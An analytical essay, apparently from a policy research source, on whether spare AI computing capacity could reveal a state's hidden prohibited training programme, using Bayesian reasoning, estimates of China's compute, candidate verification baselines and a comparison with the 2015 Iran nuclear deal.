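Capacity grows more steadily than any of these. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because newer chips suit the work better. A country with the latest chips could therefore add capacity for agents almost twice as fast as growth in its total computing power would suggest.

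Suppose that over a year customers run three times as many tasks, each task takes four times as many tokens because agents do more of the work, and engineers cut the chip-hours per token to a fifth. Customers then need 3 × 4 ÷ 5 = 2.4 times as much compute, and capacity that grows 2.5-fold stays almost full. If each task takes only twice as many tokens, they need 1.2 times as much, and the same new capacity leaves more than half of all chips idle. To know which will happen, an analyst would have to predict how many tokens agents will use per task.

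Investors who expect a shortage often cite the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people use so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. Between late August and late November 2026, the price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million, according to Ornn. Ramp, which manages spending for tens of thousands of American companies, found that their spending on tokens rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Its co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded that the paradox had failed for two months, because much office work does not need a smarter model once one is good enough.

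The next figures were stronger. In the week to 15 November, companies on Ramp spent 12% more than a month earlier, buying 27% more tokens at prices 11% lower. Spending can also stay flat while use of compute rises, if customers buy more tokens at lower prices.

The shift from training to inference changes how many spare chips a normal business needs. Deloitte, a consulting firm, expected inference to take about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. The shift is uneven, and Anthropic still spent four times as much on developing models as on serving customers, according to its accounts. A training run can use every chip around the clock, but a public service needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If the peak load is twice the average, a company that needs 100,000 chips on average must have 200,000, and half of them will be idle on average unless it fills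 the quiet hours with training or other work that can wait.

### How far forecasts disagree

In November 2026, well-informed people made opposite predictions about the same market. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said that demand would exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said that demand was growing faster than the industry could build. Dell sells servers and CoreWeave sells computing power. The head of a Goldman Sachs trading desk wrote that oversupply was the greatest medium-term risk, ahead of electricity and permits. Forecasts of a glut, such as MacCarthy's, cover the same years in which Bank of America expected a shortage. The bank projected that demand would exceed supply through 2029, according to a summary that accompanies Tunguz's April article.

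Forecasts of data centers' electricity use vary widely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. The high estimate is 78% above the low one, only four years after publication. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would use from about 700 to more than 1,700 terawatt-hours in 2035, depending on the scenario.

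China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports a single projection, from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, that China's data centers will use 774 terawatt-hours in 2030. That implies they now use about 200 terawatt-hours a year. The National Energy Administration recorded 49.4 terawatt-hours for "internet data services" in the first half of 2026, about half that rate. The official category is presumably narrower, but if a state declared one figure and a verifier used the other, the state would appear to have either twice or half the capacity it needed.

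An earlier forecast gives some idea of how large the errors can be. Berkeley Lab's previous study, from 2016, estimated that American data centers used about 70 terawatt-hours in 2014 and expected them to use about 73 in 2020. The laboratory later estimated that they used 76 in 2018 and more than twice that in 2023. The 2016 forecast extrapolated from a period when better equipment had offset almost all growth in demand. That period ended largely because of AI servers, which were a small share of all servers at the time of the forecast.

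More recent forecasts of chip rents proved wrong within months. Until late 2025 most observers expected the H100 to become much cheaper as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis, and financial analysts criticised companies that assumed their chips would earn money for six years. Li recalls people asking why anyone needed a price index when compute would "keep going down forever". In the spring of 2026 SemiAnalysis concluded that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, and the B200's rent doubled again before it started to fall. Anyone who had planned data centers using the 2025 forecasts would by then have built too few.

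### One plan, two outcomes

A state that plans data center capacity has to commit to a forecast of demand growth before it builds. Suppose its customers keep 100,000 chips busy today. Its data centers take two years to build, and officials expect demand to triple each year, so they plan for 100,000 × 3 × 3 = 900,000 chips. Assume for simplicity that all the chips are equally fast and that customers could keep them in use all the time.

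| Actual growth in demand | Chips needed after two years | Outcome with 900,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 400,000 | 500,000 spare, 56% of the total |
| 3-fold a year, as planned | 900,000 | Balance |
| 5-fold a year | 2,500,000 | 1,600,000 short |

Officials made the same honest plan in every row. If demand doubles each year, the state ends up with more than twice the chips it needs. If demand grows fivefold, the state can serve barely a third of it, and its companies will ration customers, as Chinese companies did in April 2026.

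The ratio of capacity to need is (planned growth ÷ actual growth)^years, so a forecasting error compounds over the time it takes to build. If officials plan for demand to triple each year and it doubles instead, capacity is 1.5 times need after one year, 2.25 times after two and almost 3.4 times after three. Slow builders therefore tend to have larger surpluses than fast ones, even if their forecasts are equally wrong.

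The surplus can also disappear quickly. If demand keeps doubling and the state builds nothing more, customers will need 800,000 chips one year after the data centers open, leaving 11% spare, and will need the rest about two months later. An inspector would find half a million unexplained chips on opening day and none 14 months later. If demand had instead grown fivefold, the state could give 100,000 chips to a prohibited training run and an inspector would find no surplus on either date, because customers would need all the others.

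## How much should a surplus change an analyst's mind?

A surplus should make an analyst more suspicious only to the extent that it is more common among cheating states than among honest ones. Statisticians measure this difference with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. If a surplus is nine times as common among cheating states, the ratio is 9 and finding one should raise suspicion considerably. If it is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and finding one should not change the analyst's mind.

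### Bayes' rule applied to a surplus

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so an analyst who sees a 5% chance of prohibited work puts the odds at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Two analysts who see the same surplus can reach different conclusions because one was more suspicious at the start.

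Suppose an analyst sees a 5% chance that a state has a hidden AI programme, and a 90% chance that such a programme would come with a visible surplus. Of 1,000 such states, 50 would have a hidden programme, and 45 of those would show a surplus. If 10% of the 950 innocent states also show a surplus, that adds 95, so 45 of the 140 states with a surplus have a hidden programme, and seeing a surplus raises the analyst's estimate from 5% to about 32%. If overbuilding is common and 80% of innocent states show a surplus, that adds 760, so the estimate rises only to 45 in 805, or about 5.6%. The likelihood ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.125 in the second.

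All these inputs are illustrative, because states have never made an agreement of this kind and there are no past cases to estimate them from. The table shows how the result changes with the analyst's initial suspicion.

| Suspicion before finding a surplus | After, if 10% of innocent states have one | After, if 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 22% |

The 80% column is probably closer to conditions in 2026, at least if an analyst compares a country's chips with the needs of its paying customers. China has idle chips, the Gulf states are building for foreign users, and American AI developers use most of their computing power on research that no customer buys. These are only a few countries, and a different definition of need would give a different rate.

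When overbuilding is common, a missing surplus should change the analyst's mind more than a surplus does. If 80% of innocent states have a surplus, 195 of the 1,000 states show none, and five of those 195 are cheating, so the estimated chance that a state is cheating falls from 5% to 2.6%. But the analyst can rely on this only if cheating states show a surplus 90% of the time. A government that knows about the test can avoid building spare capacity or hide its project among its commercial work. If only 60% of cheating states had a surplus, against 80% of innocent ones, finding a surplus would lower the estimate from 5% to 3.8%.

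### How much compute a prohibited project needs

A useful reference is a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that lawmakers and AI companies have treated as a starting point for regulation. An H100 chip's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that, as in well-run training, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The run would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours, the work of some 32,000 H100s for three months or 7,900 for a year. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million.

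China's unused chip-hours look enormous by comparison. In the 2025 national count, which covers only some of the country's chips, 2.4 billion of 3.8 billion chip-hours were idle, enough for about 35 reference runs.

Many powerful models now need less compute than the reference. Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms and that compute tracks progress less closely than outsiders expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. A run of that size needs about 7 million chip-hours,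 and China's unused chip-hours would cover almost 350 such runs.

The disclosure has limits. The opening post of backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, and noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and considered a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them. At that size, China's unused hours would cover about 12 runs.

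### Why much idle capacity is unsuitable

The figure of 35 runs wrongly assumes that idle hours are interchangeable. In a large training run, thousands of chips each handle part of the model or the data and exchange results after every step, so the slowest chip or connection holds up all the others. Ten thousand idle chips spread across ten cities are therefore much less useful for training than ten thousand in one building.

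CAICT, the institute that counted the chip-hours, says that the first stage of training a large model needs a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. Smaller centers are suitable for adapting existing models, training small ones and answering users' requests. *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026) reports that China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, out of several hundred AI computing centers. The table shows how long a cluster would take to do such training if it did nothing else and kept its chips at 40% of peak speed.

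| Cluster | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 chips a third as fast | 2.4 years | 87 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 3 days |

A typical local center could not finish the reference run before its chips were obsolete. It could finish the smaller run within a year if it had H100s, but most idle Chinese centers have chips from lesser brands.

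The number of training runs a surplus could cover also depends on chip speed. Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by the H100's. It rates Huawei's Ascend 910B at about a third of an H100 and Alibaba's chips at 15%. On chips a third as fast as the H100, the reference run takes 208 million chip-hours, so 2.4 billion idle chip-hours cover about 12 runs instead of 35.

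| Share of idle hours that a project could use | Runs on H100s | Runs on chips a third as fast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35 | 12 |
| One tenth | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The tenth is a guess and may be too low. If the 42 large clusters had exactly 10,000 chips each and were 60–75% idle, as 郭's figures for clusters of this size suggest, they alone would have 2.2 to 2.8 billion idle chip-hours a year. Some of those hours would be useless because they come from jobs that run below full load or from short gaps between jobs.

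A government can also use capacity that is unsuitable for training to support a prohibited run indirectly. It could move chatbots and other light work from a large cluster to idle chips in several small-town data centers, and then use the large cluster for training. Customers would resist if the small centers had slower chips or were far away, but a state that owned both the cluster and the centers could accept the lost business.

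### Measurement errors larger than the project

An analyst can detect a surplus only if the errors in the estimate are smaller than the surplus. Two estimates of China's compute, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published on consecutive days, show how hard it is to be that accurate.

Zakaria estimated China's supply by adding up chips that it had bought legally, smuggled or made itself, along with chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. The total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The rented chips were the largest group, at about a million, and the least certain.

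Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that Chinese AI services and laboratories need about 558,000 H100-equivalents. In this estimate, inference would keep 237,000 running continuously, but chips that answer requests are busy only about 55% of the time, so inference requires 431,000. Training accounts for the other 128,000, allowing for rounding. A verifier who stopped there and compared the total with Zakaria's count would find 2.2 million unexplained chips.

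Corvino instead assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever acquired are working at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, in new clusters that are still starting up, or waiting between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. Although the two worked independently, the match is weaker support than it looks, because Corvino thought anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Across that range, each percentage point changes the total by an average of 186,000 H100-equivalents, almost six times the number needed to complete the reference run in three months.

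A 10% error in Zakaria's total for China's capacity would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times as many as a three-month reference run needs. Over a year, those chips could do 35 reference runs, as many as all the idle hours in the Chinese count would allow. An analyst would have to know China's capacity to within about 1% to bring the error down to the size of one run.

Official figures are not that precise either. For June 2026, 赛格大道 puts China's total computing power at 2.45 million PFLOPS, while 郭 puts its AI computing power at 2.185 million. The two figures may cover different equipment, but they differ by the equivalent of roughly 265,000 H100s. If the chip-hour counts of "3.8 billion" and "1.4 billion" are each accurate to the nearest 0.1 billion, rounding alone could put the number of unused hours off by up to 100 million, which is more than the reference run needs.

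Smuggling widens the range further. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate is based partly on indictments and news investigations, and most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how many cases go undetected. A single court case can change such estimates. After American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, Zakaria raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, an increase equal to more than two reference projects.

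Estimates are imprecise for open economies too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the capacity of Google-designed chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *Coverage* reports that, as of early 2025, public information covered only 10–20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power, and covered Chinese companies particularly poorly.

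An agreement would improve these estimates by giving inspectors declarations, sales records and access to sites, but even the most optimistic proposals would leave some chips unaccounted for. In *Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China move nearly all their AI chips into data centers that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the other 1.5% of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100-equivalents were missing, those 42,000 would be enough to complete the reference run in less than ten weeks.

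### Prohibited work in a state with no surplus

A state whose chips are all busy can take some of them from commercial users. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The reference run would take a fleet that size about 41 hours, or 0.5% of a year. A government could hide such a run in the research budget of one large company.

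If China diverted 32,000 H100-equivalents from a stock of 2.8 million for three months, commercial users would lose about 1% of their computing power. They might wait slightly longer or pay slightly more, but these effects would be indistinguishable from ordinary market changes. A larger diversion would cause visible rationing, but that would not be strong evidence either, because Chinese companies rationed their services in April 2026 and no secret programme was needed to explain it.

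Outsiders cannot normally see how AI companies divide their compute, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In it, Anthropic publishes figures for its own allocation and says it plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data. Such access could reveal a diversion that a national compute total cannot, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

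States could also rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones, and neither would add to a visible surplus at home.

Some prohibited work needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers an agreement that bans research into better AI methods as well as large training runs. It cites a study of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The total was around 10^21 operations, which eight H100s at 40% of peak speed would complete in under four days. Researchers still need bigger experiments to learn which ideas work at full scale, and those are easier to detect. But a national surplus of computing power could not reveal a project small enough to run on a single server.

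### The costs of a false alarm and of a miss

How suspicious a verifier must be before it acts depends on what its mistakes would cost. A false alarm is an action against an innocent state, and a miss is a failure to act against a guilty one. *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability of a hidden programme. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The two are equal when

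*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The verifier should act above that probability. The formula assumes that acting against a guilty state prevents all the harm. If action only reduces the harm, *M* is smaller and the threshold rises.

A false alarm can lead to an intrusive inspection, which may expose commercial or military secrets, and repeated wrong accusations give a state a reason to leave the agreement. The summary of *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. If that is right, a verifier should require strong evidence before doing anything that could end the agreement.

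The argument for acting early is that a violator could benefit quickly. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, examines an arrangement in which each side could destroy the other's data centers in response to a violation. Forethought warns that detection that took several days might be too slow, because AI systems that improve their successors could already have given the violator a decisive lead. That possibility raises *M* and lowers the threshold. But a false alarm under the same arrangement could mean destroying an innocent country's data centers, so *F* rises as well.

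Failing to detect hidden chips looks less urgent under Plan A's own estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a state using only the hidden 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter in the discussion of Anthropic's disclosure argued that this period should now be shorter, because training a frontier model takes less compute than people had thought. Plan A also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could gain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could complete the reference run in about two days.

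Analysts can't calculate *F* and *M* from a formula, because they depend on what governments fear most. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the question of how certain a verifier must be among its political options and trade-offs.

A false alarm does more harm under some responses than others, so a verifier needs more than one threshold. The table rates the harm of a miss at 100 and uses an invented figure for the harm of a false alarm under each response. It then applies these figures to the earlier example to show whether finding a surplus would change what the verifier does.

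| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Does a surplus change the decision if 10% of innocent states have one? | If 80% do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 1% | Yes | No |
| Demand an inspection | 10 | 9% | Yes | No |
| Withdraw from the agreement | 300 | 75% | No | No |

If surpluses are rare among innocent states, finding one raises the verifier's suspicion from 5% to 32%, which is enough to justify an inspection but not withdrawal. If they are common, its suspicion is 5.6% with a surplus and 2.6% without one, and at either level it would ask for an explanation but not demand an inspection. The surplus could then affect a decision only if the threshold for acting lay between 2.6% and 5.6%.

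### Dismissing the sign or keeping it

Analysts have good reasons to ignore a national surplus. Its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 while overbuilding is common, and a government hiding a project can lower it further by diverting chips already in use instead of keeping spare ones. The error in the surplus estimate may also be many times the size of the project it is supposed to reveal. A weak sign can do harm if officials treat it as strong. A government that already distrusts its rival could present two million unexplained chips as proof, even though most might be in warehouses, in small data centers or on lorries.

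Analysts have two reasons to keep treating a surplus as a signal. Scher points out that data centers and chips are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint, so analysts who ignored them would give up one of the few things they can observe from outside. He also argues, in discussing lie detectors, that even weak or unreliable signals can justify a closer look. The same applies to a surplus, as long as the closer look takes few resources.

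The other reason a surplus matters is that a state could quickly redirect it to prohibited research if the agreement collapsed. This spare compute is the "dry tinder" in Forethought's title. The risk would exist even if the verifier were certain that the owner had built the surplus by mistake. It is a reason to limit or monitor spare chips, but not a reason to think that the owner is cheating today.

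The kind of surplus also affects its value as evidence. Idle chips of a minor brand in a remote town fit the known pattern of overbuilding. An idle cluster of 50,000 top Nvidia chips would be harder to explain in a month when companies were paying record rents for them. If only 10% of innocent states had such a cluster, compared with 90% of cheating states, the likelihood ratio would be 9 again. An analyst who looked only at the national total would give both surpluses the same weight.

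Bayes' rule also combines a surplus with other independent evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose an employee reports a secret programme, and such a report is ten times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. The report alone raises an analyst's suspicion from 5% to 34%. Adding a surplus with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 raises it to 37%, while adding one with a ratio of 9 raises it to 83%. Baker and colleagues likewise want several largely independent layers of verification, so that a state that defeats one still faces the others.

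Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. One overambitious building programme would produce idle chips, empty server halls and low electricity use, so these are not three independent signs of a hidden stock of computing power. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own. An analyst who multiplied the three ratios would go from a 5% suspicion to 97%. If all three come from the same overbuilding, the correct figure is about 32%.

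## Would any baseline hold well enough to flag an anomaly?

Every likelihood ratio for a surplus assumes that a verifier can tell when a country has one. To do that, the verifier needs a baseline that meets four conditions.

A baseline should change slowly, or at least predictably, because a state decides how much to build years before inspectors compare the result with the baseline. Outsiders should be able to check the figures behind it, and the state should have trouble inflating them. The test should also seldom flag an innocent state, even over many rounds. If a yearly test has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent state, and each year's result is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

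### Capacity per dollar of AI revenue

The simplest rule is a fixed ratio. A verifier flags a state if *C* ÷ *R* > *k*, where *C* is the state's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, *R* is the state's yearly AI revenue and *k* is the highest ratio the verifier will accept.

Chip rental prices give one estimate of *k*. At $2 per hour, renting an H100 costs $17,520 a year, so $1 billion would rent about 57,000 of them for a year. If a state had more than about 57,000 H100-equivalents per $1 billion of annual AI revenue, that revenue would not cover the rent on its chips, even if its companies had no other costs.

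The table applies this limit to the United States and China. The American capacity for 2025 is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for Google's own chips and for the chips OpenAI uses. It leaves out every other company, so it is a minimum. The 2026 figure is 2.5 times as large, on the assumption that capacity grew in line with chip sales. The Chinese figures are official totals, with one PFLOPS counted as one H100.

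| Country and date | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Revenue needed to avoid a flag |
|---|---|---|
| United States, end of 2025 | at least 5.7 million | $100 billion |
| United States, end of 2026 | about 14 million | $250 billion |
| China, mid-2025 | 0.79 million | $14 billion |
| China, mid-2026 | 2.2 million | $38 billion |

The strict count of AI revenue, $63–73 billion, would flag the United States in 2025, and again in 2026 unless that revenue had more than tripled. IDC's $307 billion would not flag the country in either year, although that figure includes sales outside the United States.

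Whether the rule flags China depends on what Chinese companies charge. Corvino estimated that answering requests takes about 431,000 H100-equivalents, which would rent for $7.6 billion a year. If Chinese companies only covered that cost, the rule would flag China in mid-2026 because their revenue would be a fifth of the amount required. If they earned as much per dollar of serving cost as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, their revenue would be $51 billion and China would pass. At $2 each, the chip-hours that CAICT counted as used in 2025 would have earned about $2.8 billion, far below the $14 billion needed to pass that year. But CAICT's count probably misses the technology companies' own chips, which are busier than the rest.

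The rule would therefore flag a country whose companies give away open models and charge little for chatbots, but not one with the same chips and expensive services. The limit would also depend on chip rents. SemiAnalysis recorded a rent of $1.70 an hour for an H100 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, so the number of H100s that $1 billion could rent for a year fell from 67,000 to fewer than 49,000. A verifier who adjusted the ratio to match rents would have cut every country's allowance by 28% in five months, while one who kept it fixed would have been using an out-of-date price.

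### Comparison with similar countries

A verifier could compare countries with each other instead of using revenue. One such rule flags a country whose computing capacity per dollar of economic output is more than twice the median for similar countries.

Few states are similar enough to provide a baseline. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year and the Chinese about $19 trillion, and no third country has an AI industry on their scale. The United States has 5.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 190,000 per $1 trillion of output. Zakaria's estimate of 2.8 million for China works out to about 147,000, so China would pass easily. But at the American ratio China could own 3.6 million, so it could secretly add 800,000 without standing out. That is 25 times as many as a three-month reference run of 10^26 operations needs.

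The rule would make the opposite error with the United Arab Emirates, flagging the country for selling computing power abroad. The first gigawatt of its planned campus would power about 1.1 million chips in an economy of roughly half a trillion dollars, more than ten times the American ratio of chips to GDP.

One advantage of comparing countries is that a state cannot easily inflate its rivals' figures. But if companies everywhere overbuild together, the median rises too, and the test becomes most lenient when spare chips are most plentiful.

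### Departure from a country's own trend

Past growth could also serve as the baseline. If *g* is a country's usual growth factor and *m* a margin for error, the verifier would flag the country when its capacity this period exceeds its capacity last period × *g* × (1 + *m*).

China's official total for AI computing capacity roughly doubled in six months, from 788,000 PFLOPS in mid-2025 to 1.59 million at the end of the year. A verifier who expected it to double again would have predicted 3.2 million for mid-2026, but the official total was 2.185 million. If the three totals cover the same equipment, China could have hidden the equivalent of a million H100s and its true capacity would still have matched the prediction.

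If the verifier had instead started from the first half of 2026, when capacity grew 37%, a return to the previous year's pace would have put China 47% above trend, and an ordinary boom would have looked like a secret programme. Epoch AI's chip sales figures show that world growth has been just as uneven.

A patient government can also raise the verifier's baseline if it overbuilds by a few per cent each period. The excess becomes part of the expected trend, and no single increase is large enough to trigger the test.

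### A minimum utilization rate

Beijing already sets a baseline of this kind for its own data centers, which are supposed to reach 60% utilization. An international verifier would divide the chip-hours used by the chip-hours available and flag any state below the minimum.

A rule that flags utilization below 60% could flag China alone or both China and the United States, depending on how the verifier defines utilization. China would have failed in 2025, based on CAICT's figure of 36.8%. No equivalent count exists for 2026, but Zhang Jin's estimate of under 30% would also fail, though it measures speed as well as hours. The United States would pass in both years if the verifier measured leased space, since landlords there expect about 1% to be vacant. It would fail if the verifier measured useful output as a share of the theoretical maximum, because even Meta's carefully tuned training runs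 reached only 38–43%.

It would also have flagged China in April 2026, when Chinese companies were rationing their services for lack of suitable chips.

The rule's worst flaw is that a prohibited training run improves a state's score. The reference run takes about 69 million chip-hours. If China had done one on the idle chips in CAICT's count, utilization would have risen from 36.8% to 38.7%. To reach 60%, China would have needed another 880 million busy chip-hours, or about 13 such runs. A state that kept to the agreement could pass by running pointless calculations, so the rule would waste electricity without hindering states that cheat.

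### Only large clusters of advanced chips

Most of the idle capacity in China is in small centers or on chips that customers don't want. A verifier could ignore it and look only at sites able to train a large model quickly. It would add up the capacity of linked clusters above some size, say 10,000 advanced chips, and flag a state whose total exceeds the large-scale work it has declared.

A rule that covers only large sites is the best of the rules that depend on need. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, against several hundred AI computing centers, so a verifier would have far fewer sites to understand. Large sites are also easier to find from outside. The rule would have ignored the half-empty thousand-chip center in a western city, which is the most common innocent explanation for a surplus.

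Choosing the size is difficult. A cluster of 9,000 H100s, just below the threshold, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 11 months and one of 10^25 in 32 days. A state could also split a run between sites. China Unicom has already trained a model across data centers 300 kilometers apart with little loss of efficiency. *Verification for International AI Governance* pessimistically assumes that such distributed training will become easy, and concludes that rules on AI development must cover small data centers as well as large ones.

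The United States adopted a threshold of this type for a different purpose in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export chips to a data center abroad that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them, far below 10,000.

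The American rule adds up the capacity of data centers that share work over a network, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting capacity among sites. But officials then have to decide which sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A company that did so might fall below the threshold without removing any chips.

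A cluster rule would give the verifier fewer sites to ask about, but the verifier would still have to judge how much research is normal, because much research needs large clusters of the newest chips.

### The numbers in the 2015 Iran deal

Negotiators can also abandon the question of need and agree on a number. Iran and the six powers did so in July 2015, after 20 months of argument over "practical needs". Their agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set these main limits on enrichment:

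| Limit | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest model, the IR-1, at the Natanz site | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Enrichment at the underground Fordow site | None | 15 years |

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges at the time. It put the surplus machines into storage monitored by international inspectors and could take them out only to replace broken ones.

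The ceiling of 5,060 centrifuges matched no estimate of what the Bushehr reactor needed. The Carnegie Endowment's comparison implies an output of about 0.8 separative work units per machine a year, or about 4,000 for all 5,060. That is 4% of Hibbs's figure for the reactor and 2% of Salehi's. If Russia was going to supply all the fuel, even 4,000 units was more than Iran needed.

American officials defended the limits in the Iran nuclear deal by pointing to how long cheating would take. They said Iran could previously have made enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and would need at least a year under the deal. The parties could therefore agree on limits while still disagreeing about Iran's civilian needs.

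A ceiling also makes an excess easy to flag. Facilities report the type, quantity, form and location of their nuclear material, and the IAEA, as Krawec describes, compares those reports with what its inspectors find. In July 2019 the inspectors measured Iran's uranium stock at 205 kg, against a limit of 202.8 kg. The excess was about 1%, and nobody disputed it. Zakaria's estimate of China's computing power, by contrast, ranges from 36% below the median to 71% above it.

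But clear evidence of a breach didn't save the agreement. Iran openly exceeded the limit a year after the United States withdrew from the deal, which it did while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. A ceiling makes it possible to tell whether a party has exceeded the limit, but not whether the parties still want one.

### What a compute ceiling would need every year

Iran's limits could stand for ten or fifteen years because the things behind them hardly moved. The equivalents for AI move all the time.

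| Part of the ceiling | Iran, 2015 | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One model of centrifuge | A conversion between chip models, revised whenever a new one appears |
| Commercial need | One power reactor with a steady appetite | Demand that can double or triple in a year |
| Amount needed to cheat | Set by physics | Falls as training methods improve |
| Place | Named sites inside Iran | Data centers at home and rented chips abroad |

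Growth alone would force the parties to renegotiate. If they set a ceiling 25% above a state's present stock, and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the state would reach the ceiling in less than three months. To last a full year, the ceiling would have to be 2.5 times the present stock. If commercial demand then stalled at today's level, the state could legally keep adding chips up to the ceiling, and 60% of its chips would be spare. A three-year ceiling would need to be almost 16 times the present stock.

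The parties could set each state's ceiling by formula instead of as a fixed number, for example by allowing each state a fixed share of the world's chips. This works badly when a state holds a large share of those chips. A country allowed a 60% share that added a million chips would raise its own ceiling by 600,000. Indexing the ceiling to revenue or tokens would bring back the weaknesses of declared demand.

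New chips would cause a separate argument over how to measure computing power, because the latest ones run AI agents much better than their raw speed suggests. Countries with many of them would want to count raw speed, while countries with older chips would want to count speed on real tasks. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal avoided this problem by limiting the country to one model of centrifuge for enrichment for a decade. A similar freeze on chip models would stop most of the industry's progress in efficiency.

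Chips rented abroad could count toward the ceiling of the host country or of the customer's home country. About a million of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If chips counted by location, China could move its growth to Malaysia. If they counted by the customer's headquarters, as under the new American rule, cloud companies would have to identify and report the real owner of every large customer.

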